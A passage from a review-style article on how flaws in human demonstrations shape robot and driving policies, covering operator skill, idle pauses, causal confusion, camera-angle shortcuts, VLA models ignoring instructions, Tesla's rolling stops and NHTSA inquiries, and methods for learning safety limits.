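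These control experiments stopped at recording demonstrations. The team did not train separate policies on demonstrations from slow and fast systems, so the link between delay and robot behaviour is inferred from separate experiments. *How to Train Your Robots?* (Li, Cui and Sadigh, 2025) comes closer to testing that link. For each of three tasks, one person recorded 100 demonstrations with each of three methods: guiding the arm by hand, using a virtual-reality controller, and using a spacemouse, a small joystick-like device. The person practised all three methods equally beforehand.

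Hand guidance gave the most consistent actions and produced the best policies for opening a drawer and turning over a glass. It did worse for pressing a sanitizer pump because the recording included the arm's positions but not the force the person applied. The same person therefore produced better or worse training data depending on the device and the task. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 20 trials per policy and one demonstrator.

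### Skilled and unskilled operators

Practice also changes the recordings. Over five to seven weeks of continuous data collection, six Maniformer operators went from about 180–400 successful items an hour to 790–1,030. According to the company's logs, experienced operators more often move several body parts at once, while novices tend to move them one at a time.

Experiments on operator skill go back at least to 2021, when *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues) introduced the robomimic benchmark. The nut-and-peg recordings by better and worse operators that Belkhale and colleagues analysed come from this benchmark. For each of several simulated tasks, one experienced operator gave 200 demonstrations, and a mixed group of two experienced, two adequate and two inexperienced operators gave 50 each, for a total of 300.

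On the nut-and-peg task, plain behaviour cloning succeeded 78.7% of the time with the single expert's data and 52.7% with the mixed data, even though the mixed data had 100 more demonstrations. A version with a memory of recent observations dropped less, from 84.0% to 78.0%. The memory may help a policy identify which operator's behaviour it is continuing.

The effect of adding poor demonstrations also depended on whether the learner had memory. Mandlekar and colleagues added 100 demonstrations from the worst operators to 100 from the best. Success fell from 58.7% to 46.7% for plain cloning but rose from 66.0% to 73.3% for the version with memory.

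Their most surprising results came from offline reinforcement learning, which also receives a reward for completing the task and should therefore be able to ignore bad actions. When the demonstrations came from partly trained computer programs, one such method, BCQ, succeeded at lifting a cube 91.3% of the time, compared with 65.3% for plain cloning. With human demonstrations, it usually did worse than cloning. In one test, an operator recorded two attempts from each of 100 starting positions, one that put a can in the bin and one that threw it outside. BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time and plain cloning 64.0%, even though the rewards showed which attempts had failed.

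That reversal is a reason for caution about artificial errors in general. People's mistakes depend on what they just did and what they are trying to do next, and a computer-generated mistake or a fixed offset may lack that structure. Success rates also depend heavily on the training and scoring procedure. With plain cloning on the nut task, Mandlekar and colleagues got 58.7% for the better operators and 22.0% for the worse ones, reporting the best of many saved versions of each policy. Belkhale and colleagues got 36% and 2%, also a large gap.

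The worse operators on the nut task were less consistent in their grasp and also slower, taking about 350 time steps per demonstration compared with 190 for the better operators. Comparing the two groups cannot show which difference made the policies worse. Differences in pace may be enough, since *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?* (2025) reports that policies perform worse when demonstrators work at different speeds, even if they are experts.

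Demonstrations that all succeed at a task can still differ in how well they train a robot. In *Learning Where it Matters*, Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) trained the same type of policy on data from either an experienced operator or a novice who had made only a couple of practice attempts. They discarded failed demonstrations, of which the novice had slightly fewer (27, against the experienced operator's 30, when stacking LEGO bricks). The robot stacked the bricks in 60% of 50 trials after learning from the experienced operator and in 22% after learning from the novice. The novice's recordings were longer and more variable in speed, and the novice often solved the task in different ways. On a second task, putting a box on a tightly packed shelf, the rates were 38% and 34%, too close to show a clear difference. Because the study compared only one novice with one experienced operator,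 the effect of inexperience cannot be separated from the habits of those individuals.

In *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026) had 18 novices and four experts steer a simulated robot hand to put a mug in a box. The novices who saw the ordinary display succeeded in 53% of attempts, and the experts in 90%. To compare only the quality of the demonstrations, the researchers trained each policy on 100 successful ones. Policies that observed the scene as a cloud of 3D points completed the task within 400 steps in 62% of runs after learning from experts, and in about 48% after learning from those novices.

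A third of the novices saw a simplified hand with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. They recorded more successes than the other novices, 441 in 600 attempts, but their data produced the weakest novice policy when the policy observed the 3D points (46.3%). When the policy observed the positions of the finger joints and the mug, their data produced the strongest novice policy (57.3%), though by only one point. The 11-point improvement appeared in all five training runs and is firmer evidence than the ranking. It suggests that robots learn more easily from demonstrations when they observe the features the operator focused on.

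These novices may not be typical of the people who will teach robots at home. *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on demonstrations from five older adults, four of them aged 79 to 86, who had 30 minutes to try the controls and stopped when they were tired.

### One pause, four policies

The Maniformer experiments used only π0.5, and the same fault might affect another policy quite differently. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) trained four policies on recordings of a cheap robot arm putting a ball in a basket. The operator usually waited at the start of a recording before moving, for a median of 2.8 seconds, and these pauses made up 17.4% of all frames.

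Diffusion Policy learned to wait from demonstrations that opened with idle time, and the arm failed to start in 106 of 110 trials. After Cowling cut the idle openings from the same demonstrations, it failed to start in 15 of 150 trials, and successes rose from 3 in 110 to 49 in 150. SmolVLA, a small VLA model trained on the uncut recordings, failed to start in 94 of 200 trials. π0.5 and ACT, a Transformer that Cowling trained from scratch, learned from the same uncut recordings but started in all 610 of their trials.

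The difference is far too large to be noise, even though scores differed by two successes on average when Cowling tested the same trained policy twice on ten ball positions. The trimmed and untrimmed policies were tested on different days, but a newly trained untrimmed policy, tested alongside the trimmed ones, failed to start in nine of ten trials. Two other untrimmed policies, trained with a slightly different procedure, started in 12 of 20 trials, so an idle opening does not always freeze the robot.

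A possible reason is how far ahead each policy plans. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA predict about 1.6 seconds of movement, so at the start of most demonstrations they are trained only to stay still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, which is long enough to include the operator's first movement. But this explanation cannot account for π0.5, which predicts only about 1.7 seconds and never froze. Its resistance to idle openings does fit the Maniformer result that π0.5 did not consistently reproduce long pauses. If the Maniformer team had trained Diffusion Policy on the same pauses and detours, the main problem might have been that the robot stopped altogether.

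## Experiments on shortcuts and missing information

A robot can learn the wrong rule even from demonstrations without fumbles or pauses, because training pushes its policy to rely on whatever best predicts the operator's actions. The operator may not have based the decision on that cue.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example, which is a car. Suppose a camera films the road ahead and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. A policy can match the recordings almost perfectly with the rule "brake when the light is on". On the road, the light stays off until the policy brakes, so the policy never brakes for a pedestrian. A policy trained with the dashboard masked has to use the pedestrian instead. Researchers call it causal confusion when a policy treats an effect of an action, or something that merely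 accompanies it, as its cause. Testing the policy on held-out recordings doesn't expose the fault, because a human is braking in those recordings too and the light still comes on.

### Policies that copy their last action

In simulation, de Haan and colleagues produced the same effect by adding the previous action to the policy's input. In the Atari game Pong, they printed it as a number in the corner of the screen. The policy trained with the number predicted the expert's moves better than one trained without it, but scored lower when it played. Across their tasks, policies with the extra information either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never did.

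A few consecutive images reveal how a robot has been moving, so a policy that receives them can learn to repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who waits at a red light and then pulls away. A policy that always repeats the driver's previous action is wrong only once, when the light turns green. In a recording of 300 steps, it would match the driver about 99.7% of the time, but a car that followed it would never leave the light. Wen and colleagues call this the copycat problem and expect it whenever successive actions are similar and past images reveal past actions, as in most robot recordings.

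To check whether the cloned policy was copying its own earlier actions, the researchers trained a second network to predict each action from the previous nine. The cloned policy's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six simulated control tasks. In the humanoid task, the prediction error was about 38 times smaller for the cloned policy than for the expert. In the cheetah task, some of the simulated cheetahs never started to run.

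*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) traces similar reports back to 2006 and treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as names for one problem. Many designers responded by giving their policies no memory, but a robot without memory can't tell whether it has already put the sugar in the coffee.

Newer policies, such as diffusion policies, can make too little use of past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that, by their measure, the link between one action and the next was 10 to 100 times weaker in diffusion policies than in the demonstrations. Policies that output a single best guess copied past actions more than the demonstrators did. Training the diffusion policies to predict past actions along with future ones restored the link and roughly tripled their success.

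Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *BPP*, attribute the remaining trouble to how few of the possible histories the training data covers. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, and operators record only a few, mostly from runs that go well. Once the robot misses a grasp, its history may resemble nothing in the training data. In one simulated task, the robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and the team trained its network to track how many buttons the robot had pressed. This made the count more accurate on expert recordings, but on the robot's own attempts the count's accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and task success fell from 56% to 19%.

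The same team then tried four tasks that require memory on a real two-armed robot. Policies succeeded 14.4% of the time on average when given only the current image, and 12.8% when given a plain history. With a history, the robot sometimes made the motion of dropping marshmallows into a bowl when its gripper was empty. Success rose to 53.6% when the policy received only the current image and images of a few key moments, such as the opening of a drawer, chosen by a vision-language model.

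Some large models now use their memory as intended. In *SimpleMemVLA* (2026), researchers hid one completed pick-and-place from the policy's video record, and the policy's count of completed moves fell by one. In *MEM* (2026), Torne, Pertsch and colleagues added memory to π0.6, a successor to π0.5, and the model still matched the version without memory on tasks that didn't need any. They attribute much of this to varied pretraining data, which they think prevents accidental correlations. Their experiments don't isolate the effect of variety, but they do show that memory works much better when the model has it during pretraining than when engineers add it at the end.

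### Camera angles that give away the task

The brake light is a misleading cue within each recording. When laboratories pool their data, coincidences can also arise across the whole collection. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, worked out when this happens. They divide whatever shapes an observation into relevant factors u, such as the object's position and the instruction, and irrelevant factors v, such as the camera angle and the background. The right action depends only on u. A policy has learned a shortcut if its output also depends on v, and it has the opportunity to do so when the two are dependent in the training data:

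p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) p_train(v)

They measure this dependence by normalised mutual information:

Ī(u, v) = 2 I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)]

The entropy H measures how varied a factor is, in bits. It is 0 for a factor that never changes, 1 for a factor with two equally common values and 2 for one with four. The mutual information I is the number of bits that one factor reveals about another. Ī is 0 if the two factors are independent and 1 if each determines the other.

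Suppose two laboratories contribute equal amounts of data and have no camera angles or tasks in common, but each varies its angles and tasks independently. The angle reveals which laboratory made the recording, and that is all it reveals about the task, so I is exactly one bit. Each factor's overall entropy is the average of its entropies in the two laboratories, plus one bit for the choice of laboratory. Writing C for the sum of the four separate entropies (u and v in each laboratory), this gives

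Ī(u, v) = 2 / (C/2 + 2) = 4 / (C + 4)

If each laboratory has one angle and one task, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common angles and four equally common tasks, every entropy is 2 bits, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3.

After that drop, the mutual information is still one bit, so a single image identifies the laboratory and rules out half the tasks. Variety within each laboratory makes the shortcut less useful, because the angle no longer identifies a single task, but the shortcut disappears only if the laboratories overlap.

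Xing and colleagues also give an upper bound on Ī for overlapping datasets. The bound falls to zero when the overlap is complete, but the proof also assumes that shared angles and tasks are equally common in both laboratories. Suppose one laboratory uses angle 1 in 99% of its recordings and task 1 in 99%, and the other uses angle 2 and task 2 just as often. Every angle and task then appears in both datasets, but Ī is still 0.86, so a few shared recordings may do little to reduce it.

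Real collections are more like the two separate laboratories. Xing and colleagues examined 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, a large public pool of robot recordings. Of 182,158 tasks, only 165 overlapped between datasets. The opening images within each dataset also varied far less than the images in standard image collections. In a dataset from a Berkeley laboratory, people's activity changed the background when the task changed, accidentally linking background and task. When Xing and colleagues told three models trained on Open X-Embodiment to put a spoon on a towel in a simulator, all three tried to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different part of the pool.

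The researchers tested the theory with LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated manipulation tasks. The robot had to put a bowl on a red plate, and the bowl started in one of ten places named in the instruction. The training data paired some starting places with one range of camera angles and the rest with another. The team then swapped the pairing and had people score how often the robot went for the wrong place. Widening each range, moving the ranges closer together and adding starting places all reduced the shortcut and raised success above zero. This held for the pretrained π0 and for small models trained from scratch, except that adding starting places did not help Diffusion Policy, which receives no instruction. The team chose angles near the point where behaviour changed, so these tests show the direction of the effect but give little evidence of how often ordinary datasets cause it.

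Adding camera angles can also make a dataset worse, so a buyer can't judge its quality by counting them. When the team went from two angles to ten by giving each task its own angle, the success of MiniVLA, a small VLA model, fell to zero on new combinations. With ten equally common tasks split between two angles, Ī is 0.46 and each angle leaves five possible tasks, whereas with a separate angle for every task, Ī is 1 and the angle identifies the task.

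The most practical result comes from a real robot arm. Operators recorded 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate with the left camera, and 20 of doing the same with a snack bag with the right camera. Both bags were on the table every time. After fine-tuning, π0's success rate was only 0.2 when the team swapped the cameras, and it often picked up the bag paired with that camera in training. The team then added demonstrations with a third object, recorded from both cameras. Success on the swapped combinations rose to 0.75, and the people scoring the videos saw no remaining sign of the shortcut, even though each bag was still recorded from only one camera. If the four recorded pairings of object and camera are equally common, adding the third object lowers Ī from 1 to 0.4.

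The rates appear to come from 20 trials each, so the true gain could be anywhere from about 24 to 73 percentage points. The team did not test adding the same number of demonstrations without linking the two views, so part of the gain may come from having more data. But the method took little extra effort, and a laboratory can use it whenever it knows which two things are correlated.

### What the operator knew and the robot did not see

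Recordings can also leave out the cue that the operator relied on. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, the Maniformer study that added detours to demonstrations, also tested this. The team placed a block outside the robot's initial field of view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it down. Operators demonstrated the task in three ways, and the team ran 30 trials of each resulting policy:

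| How the operator chose the arm | Correct arm | Successful pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room and saw the block | 50% | 33% |
| Shared the robot's view but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Made the robot lean over and look first | 100% | 60% |

Guessing would pick the correct arm half the time. In the demonstrations used for the first two rows, the opening image looks the same whether the block is on the left or the right, so more recordings of the same kind would not help. Restricting operators to the robot's view made little difference because they still acted on what they already knew. Looking first worked because it brought the block into view before the choice of arm.

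The improvement in arm choice from 53% to 100% is well beyond chance (95% confidence interval 27 to 64 points). The improvement in pick-and-place from 40% to 60% could be luck with so few trials, and the robot still failed 40% of the time after choosing the right arm. Leaning over to look also makes a demonstration longer, so a filter that removes detours might remove the movement that made the choice possible. If the block leaves the camera's view again before the arm moves, the policy needs memory, which brings back the risk of copying.

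### Following the scene instead of the instruction

If each training scene has only one task, a policy can learn to infer the task from the scene alone, and ordinary tests will not reveal that it ignores the instruction. Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, deleted the instructions from LIBERO. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, still succeeded 69.1% of the time, down from 97.1%, and π0.5 succeeded 51.7% of the time, down from 96.9%. In LIBERO-Goal, where all the tasks share a scene, both succeeded only about 10% of the time.

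This helps explain why *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that changing the wording of instructions barely affected OpenVLA-OFT. Tests with translated instructions suggest that the model can complete some tasks without understanding the instructions, so the *LIBERO-Plus* result is not good evidence that it understands language well. In *When Does Language Matter?* (2026), the model succeeded on 97.6% of one group of LIBERO tasks with French instructions, almost the same as with English ones. In another group, LIBERO-Goal, French instructions lowered its success rate from 97.9% to 15.2%, evidently because it couldn't understand them.

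Fang and colleagues also gave the models new instructions that were feasible in familiar scenes. π0.5 completed the new task 13.2% of the time and the old one 60.9% of the time. The 60.9% is stronger evidence that the model ignored the instruction, because failure at a new task could just mean that the robot lacks the skill. When the team removed the object that the old task required in one group of these tests, average success on the new tasks across three models doubled from 20% to 40%, so the models already had some of the skill.

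A few demonstrations of the neglected tasks can help. On a real arm, Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with 20 demonstrations of one task in each scene and varied the number for the alternative tasks. Increasing that number from zero to two raised successes in ten trials from 0 to 4, 0 to 2, 3 to 8 and 0 to 8 on four alternatives. They also tried a method that needs no new demonstrations, which computes the action with and without the instruction and then exaggerates the difference. This raised π0.5's success rate on the new simulated tasks from 13.2% to 21.7%, still well below its rate on the old ones.

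Better labels help too. *CAST* (2025) added labels for alternative behaviours to existing recordings. This improved instruction-following by 27% in navigation and doubled the success rate in manipulation tasks with distracting objects on the table. The model trained without those labels could still follow an instruction like "move between the rows of chairs", because avoiding collisions was enough.

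Instructions about *how* to do a task have even less effect. In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) reran simulated failures with a correction added to each instruction. For three general-purpose VLA models, accurate corrections rescued 12.8% of 390 failures, and corrections with the advice reversed rescued 11.8%. Simply retrying with different random numbers rescued 28.2%, but the retries had an advantage because the corrected runs kept the random numbers that had already led to failure. Accurate and reversed corrections can be compared fairly because both kept those numbers, and their results were almost the same.

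Park and colleagues suspect that robots fail to follow corrections such as "from the left" because of how datasets label recordings. A recording typically has one instruction throughout, even though the robot's actions keep changing, so nothing in the data connects such a phrase with a movement. They retrained models on the same demonstrations with a description for each segment. The robots then moved in the direction given by a correction in about 84% of episodes, compared with 53% under the original labels and 50% expected by chance. Task success did not consistently improve. On new tests that required a specified path around a transparent barrier, or a grasp on a particular part of an object, none of the models followed the instructions reliably.

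### Would more data solve it?

Larger and more varied datasets may remove many of these shortcuts. A coincidence between a camera angle and a task is less likely to persist in recordings from thousands of homes than in those from two laboratories. One of Sobol Mark and colleagues' real tasks, swapping mugs at a coffee machine, provides some evidence for this. As the team added demonstrations, the policy with a plain history first got worse, but it eventually caught up with the policy that received key moments.

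However, dataset size alone is a poor guide. Ten times as many recordings with the same pairings leave Ī unchanged, because 4/(C + 4) does not depend on the number of recordings. Open X-Embodiment has more than a million episodes, but Xing and colleagues point out that the makers of π0.5 and Google's Gemini Robotics largely avoided it, preferring data in which they held some factors fixed and varied others systematically. Even so, π0.5 went back to the old task in most of Fang and colleagues' tests. The model they tested had been fine-tuned on LIBERO, where each scene usually goes with a particular task. Broad pretraining therefore does not protect a robot whose owner fine-tunes it on 50 recordings from one kitchen.

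Augmentation, or altering the recorded images with software, takes fewer resources than collecting more data. In the experiment with the two bags, Xing and colleagues redrew each image from the other camera's position, and success on the swapped combinations rose from 0.2 to 0.55. In a separate test, pasting objects into each other's scenes cut the shortcut score from 0.8 to 0.25 on a real robot, but only from 1.0 to 0.68 in simulation.

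In *It's Not Just More Demos*, D'urso, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained small policies in simulation that succeeded 96% and 90% of the time at two tasks. Average success fell to 30% and 32% under 22 changes to lighting, background, nearby objects and surfaces, none of which affected the correct action. Retraining on 20 to 30 altered examples, picked because they disturbed the policy's output in different ways, restored more of the lost performance than retraining on the same number chosen at random. These policies learned from only 50 and 200 demonstrations, so large pretrained models may be less fragile.

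Someone still has to decide which changes are irrelevant. D'urso and colleagues note that a shadow can be a distraction in one situation and evidence of an object's position in another, so a policy trained to ignore shadows would lose that evidence. Altered images could not have helped the robot choose an arm either, because no camera had recorded the block. Recording a third object from both sides works only if someone has noticed that the camera angle correlates with the task. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they have not identified which shortcuts models trained on Open X-Embodiment use. A contributor who plants a cue can also choose one that nobody would think to check.

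## Unsafe habits: driving systems in use and laboratory tests

A demonstration can be smooth, successful and free of misleading cues but still break a safety limit. Most of the evidence from systems in use concerns cars, because some companies train driving systems on recordings of ordinary drivers, who often break traffic rules and usually arrive unharmed. The best-documented habit is the rolling stop, in which a driver slows to walking pace at a stop sign, looks around and drives on without stopping.

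### Rolling stops

In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, livestreamed a drive with version 12 of its driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving (FSD). Version 11 contained more than 300,000 lines of code. Musk said version 12 had basically none, not even a line for stop signs, because it learned from videos of people driving. According to Kothari (2023), in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, the car slowed at one stop sign, rolled over the painted marker and carried on. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said only 0.5% of people actually stop. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the sign because regulators insisted.

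These remarks are the most direct public evidence that a car in use learned an unsafe habit from its demonstrators, but nobody outside Tesla has compared a network trained with the rolling stops to one trained without them. A single rolling stop on one drive could also be a braking error.

The 0.5% figure is also ambiguous. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports it as the share of drivers who come to a complete halt at *all* stop signs (Musk first said 5%, and his colleague corrected him). A driver who halts at 90% of signs, independently each time, has a 0.5% chance of halting at 50 in a row. So the drivers in the training video might halt at 90% of stop signs or at only 0.5%, depending on whether Tesla counted drivers who always halt or individual stops. A policy that always took the most common action would halt at every sign in the first case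 and at none in the second.

Tesla selected its video, using only human driving that handled a situation well, according to Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, in a biography of Musk quoted by Greenspun (2023). Human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". The biography says Tesla had analysed 10 million frames by early 2023, while Teslarati says 10 million clips. Clips are more plausible, since 10 million frames would last only 77 hours at the cameras' 36 frames a second.

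Grading of this kind removes a habit only if the graders object to it. A passenger may give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through an empty junction. If only one stop in 200 is complete, each complete stop would have to count 199 times as much as a rolling one for the two kinds to have equal weight in training.

Carrier Management (2026) reports interviews with nine former labelers, who annotated good and bad driving and passed problems to engineers. They and a former Tesla engineer said that the software had still been struggling recently to avoid emergency vehicles and stop for school buses. These faults look less like habits copied from drivers than the rolling stop does, because most drivers do stop for school buses. Too few training examples or poor recognition would explain the faults at least as well as copying would.

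An earlier recall also concerned rolling stops, but engineers had designed that behaviour, perhaps with human drivers in mind, and the cars had not learned it from recordings. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) describes a function that let a car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if the owner had enabled it, visibility was good, the software detected no relevant traffic or pedestrians nearby, and every road entering the junction had a limit of 30 mph or less. Tesla introduced the function in October 2020 and recalled 53,822 cars in January 2022, when it knew of no resulting crashes.

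Tesla disabled its rolling-stop function with a software update, but a network that has learned to roll through junctions has no separate function to switch off. Engineers have to train the habit away and then test whether it has gone.

A second recall, of 362,758 cars in February 2023, covered four behaviours, including how long cars stopped at stop signs when nobody else was around and late crossings on yellow lights. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) gives no cause, and the company did not agree with the regulator's analysis. This recall also predates version 12, so it is weak evidence about imitation.

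### What crash records can establish

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened a broader investigation in October 2025. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million cars and lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most reports concern cars that drove through red lights or entered opposing lanes. Rolling stops are not among the main complaints.

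Some of the cars stopped completely at a red light and then drove into the junction while it was still red. Several did so at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. This cluster suggests a local cause, such as confusing signals or a map error, because a fault learned from drivers' general habits would probably appear at many junctions. However, the network could also have learned a local habit from local drivers.

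To trace a fault to the demonstrations, an investigator would need to find the behaviour in the training recordings and then show that the car behaves better when trained without the recordings that contain it. Crash records are not enough to establish either point, although NHTSA has requested unusually detailed ones from Tesla in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), sent that December after complaints had reached 62. For each crash, Tesla must supply a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and includes which signals the software recognised, what it planned to do and whether the car stopped.

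Such a timeline could show whether a car missed a red light or recognised it and drove on, but not where the decision to drive on came from. None of the letter's eleven requests is specifically for the training recordings, although Tesla could mention them in answering a general question about causes.

The letter also requests the number of miles people drove with FSD engaged. Without that figure, nobody can calculate a rate per mile from 58 reports across 2.88 million cars, and complaints are voluntary. In June 2026, Senator Markey's office published a letter that called the analysis behind Tesla's safety claims "weak and misleading" and urged NHTSA to strengthen its reporting requirements. Better reporting would show how often the cars break rules, but not why they do so.

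Several further cases had reached the regulator or the press by late 2026, and the cause is uncertain in each:

- By March, as Electrek reported, NHTSA was running three inquiries into FSD at once. One of them concerns crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA lists nine, one of them fatal, and is examining whether the software detects and responds to reduced visibility, which is mainly a question of perception.
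- A Tesla ran a stop sign in Buena Vista, New Jersey, and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirm driver assistance was engaged.
- In October, NHTSA opened a review of a petition about Tesla's Robotaxis, of which there are about 1,000. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four reports and no crashes.
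- In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described federal records with so much redacted that the public can learn little from them.

A car that speeds past a school may have learned to do so from human drivers, or it may have failed to notice that the school zone was active. At a stop sign, the car's speed might help distinguish between these explanations. A car that learned to roll through stops should slow down before continuing, whereas one that missed the sign should cross at full speed. The fact that driver assistance was "engaged" is consistent with both explanations.

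Tesla treats what the network learned from drivers as a reason to relax some rules. On its *Article 39* page, which concerns approval in Europe, the company complains that many provisions prevent FSD from taking "intuitive and safe actions based on its learning from training data". A slow roll through an empty junction may carry little risk, but no one can tell from the recordings whether the junction was empty or the driver failed to see a cyclist and was lucky.

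### Adding a penalty to imitation

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published the best-known experiment on this problem in 2022. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined behaviour cloning with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in simulation and receives a numerical reward. Their method, BC-SAC, looks for the policy π that maximises

E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] + λ E_D[log π(a | s)]

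The first term is the total reward R over a simulated drive, with later rewards discounted by γ. The second is ordinary cloning on the demonstrations D, weighted by λ. Both terms guide the car in familiar traffic, but the reward has the main influence in situations that the demonstrations hardly cover.

The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the road edge, and negative when it gets closer. Passing 40 cm from a parked van, for example, gives a reward of −0.6. The team left everything else to imitation, because a full definition of good driving is much harder to write down.

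The demonstrations came from more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate classifier estimated how likely each situation was to end in a collision or near miss. The team counted a test run as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. In the hardest situations, BC-SAC cut failures by 38% compared with imitation alone and by 40% compared with reinforcement learning alone. Its failure rate also varied less with difficulty (a standard deviation of 0.37, against 1.29 for cloning). Reinforcement learning alone made the car swerve and accelerate abruptly.

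This was a simulation in which the other road users replayed their recorded movements and could not react. The 38% also does not measure how many bad habits the cars had inherited. Lu and colleagues attribute the failures of imitation chiefly to the rarity of dangerous situations in the data, which gave the policy few examples of how to respond. Neither the reward nor the failure count includes traffic signs, so BC-SAC would not be penalized for copying San Francisco drivers' rolling stops.

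Later work has kept the combination but changed the details. Peng, Luo and colleagues, in *Improving Agent Behaviors with RL Fine-tuning for Autonomous Driving*, used reinforcement learning to reduce collisions in Waymo's models of other road users. *DriveDPO* (2025) fine-tunes a driving policy to favour safer trajectories, and criticises an earlier method for matching human driving style without explicitly considering safety. By August 2026, several VLA driving models used reinforcement learning, according to *SimWAM* (2026), which applies rewards directly to the part of the network that produces the car's path. The paper argues that imitation confines a car to demonstrated behaviour and reflects overall driving quality only indirectly.

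More training can help a driving model complete more of its routes while making it less safe. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports results for imitation models trained on parts of Waymo's public dataset. With further supervised training in simulation, these models generally completed more of their routes, but they consistently had more collisions and left the road more often than the versions without it.

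### A limit that nobody approaches

Lu and colleagues chose the one-metre margin themselves. A robot cannot work out such margins from careful demonstrators, because safe demonstrations never show where the limit lies.

Suppose an arm hands tools to a worker, and in every recording the gripper stays at least 60 cm from the worker's face. The true limit might be 60 cm or 30 cm, or the operators might just like to leave plenty of room. Plain cloning trains the policy the same way in each case. If the policy passes at 55 cm where the operator passed at 60 cm, the squared error is the same whether the limit is 58 cm or 10 cm.

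A method designed to infer limits can do better if it knows how people would behave without one. Let F(c) be the share of such unconstrained movements that would come closer than c. If a limit at c rules those out, the remaining movements each become more probable by a factor of 1/(1 − F(c)). Over n independent recordings, none closer than 60 cm, the evidence for a limit at c over no limit at all is

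L(c) / L(0) = (1 − F(c))⁻ⁿ, for c up to 60 cm

If 5% of unconstrained movements would come within 60 cm, 50 recordings favour a 60 cm limit over no limit by 13 to 1. If only 0.1% would, the same recordings favour it by 1.05 to 1, which is practically no evidence. Reaching 13 to 1 would then take about 2,600 recordings. A limit that nobody had any reason to approach is therefore hard to tell apart from a mere preference, an example of the earlier point that different intentions can produce identical recordings.

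The formula's value also never falls as the limit c rises, so the best-fitting limit is always the closest distance anyone reached, even if the true limit is half that.

Scobee and Sastry (2020) use this sort of reasoning in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their program starts with a known goal, predicts how a demonstrator would pursue it without constraints, and adds the constraints that best explain why some of the predicted routes are missing from the demonstrations. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) generate routes that would have been more efficient than the demonstrator's. They assume the demonstrator took the most efficient safe route, so the more efficient ones must have been forbidden.

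Both inferences depend on knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Without that knowledge, the program can mistake a cautious habit for a rule or miss a rule that people routinely break. If an operator lifts the arm too high out of habit, the robot would infer that there is an invisible obstacle and learn to avoid it. Because many cars in the recordings roll through stop signs, the program would conclude that no rule requires them to stop.

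### Unsafe examples and explicit limits

Labelled recordings could supply the missing information. One in which the gripper came within 20 cm and the worker flinched would place the limit between 20 and 60 cm. A label at 40 cm would halve that range, and two more, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow it to 5 cm. The choice of distances matters more than the number of labels, because a hundred recordings of the gripper hitting a dummy would not narrow the 20 to 60 cm range.

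Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDICE*, developed a method for learning from a small set of demonstrations labelled unsafe and a larger unlabelled set that mixes safe and unsafe behaviour. The idea is a subtraction. If a fraction α of the unlabelled data is unsafe, the safe behaviour is

d_safe = (d_unlabelled − α d_unsafe) / (1 − α)

where each d is how often a given action occurs in a given situation. Suppose the arm passes close to the worker in 50% of the unlabelled recordings and 95% of the unsafe ones, and α is 40%. Close passes then make up 20% of the safe behaviour, so the policy should choose them much less often. In simulated control tasks, the method produced safer policies than the alternatives without lowering their task reward.

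The result depends on α. With the same recordings, estimating α at 20% instead of 40% would leave close passes at 39%. The labelled examples must also represent the unsafe behaviour in the larger set, because labels for fast movements would do little to remove forceful ones.

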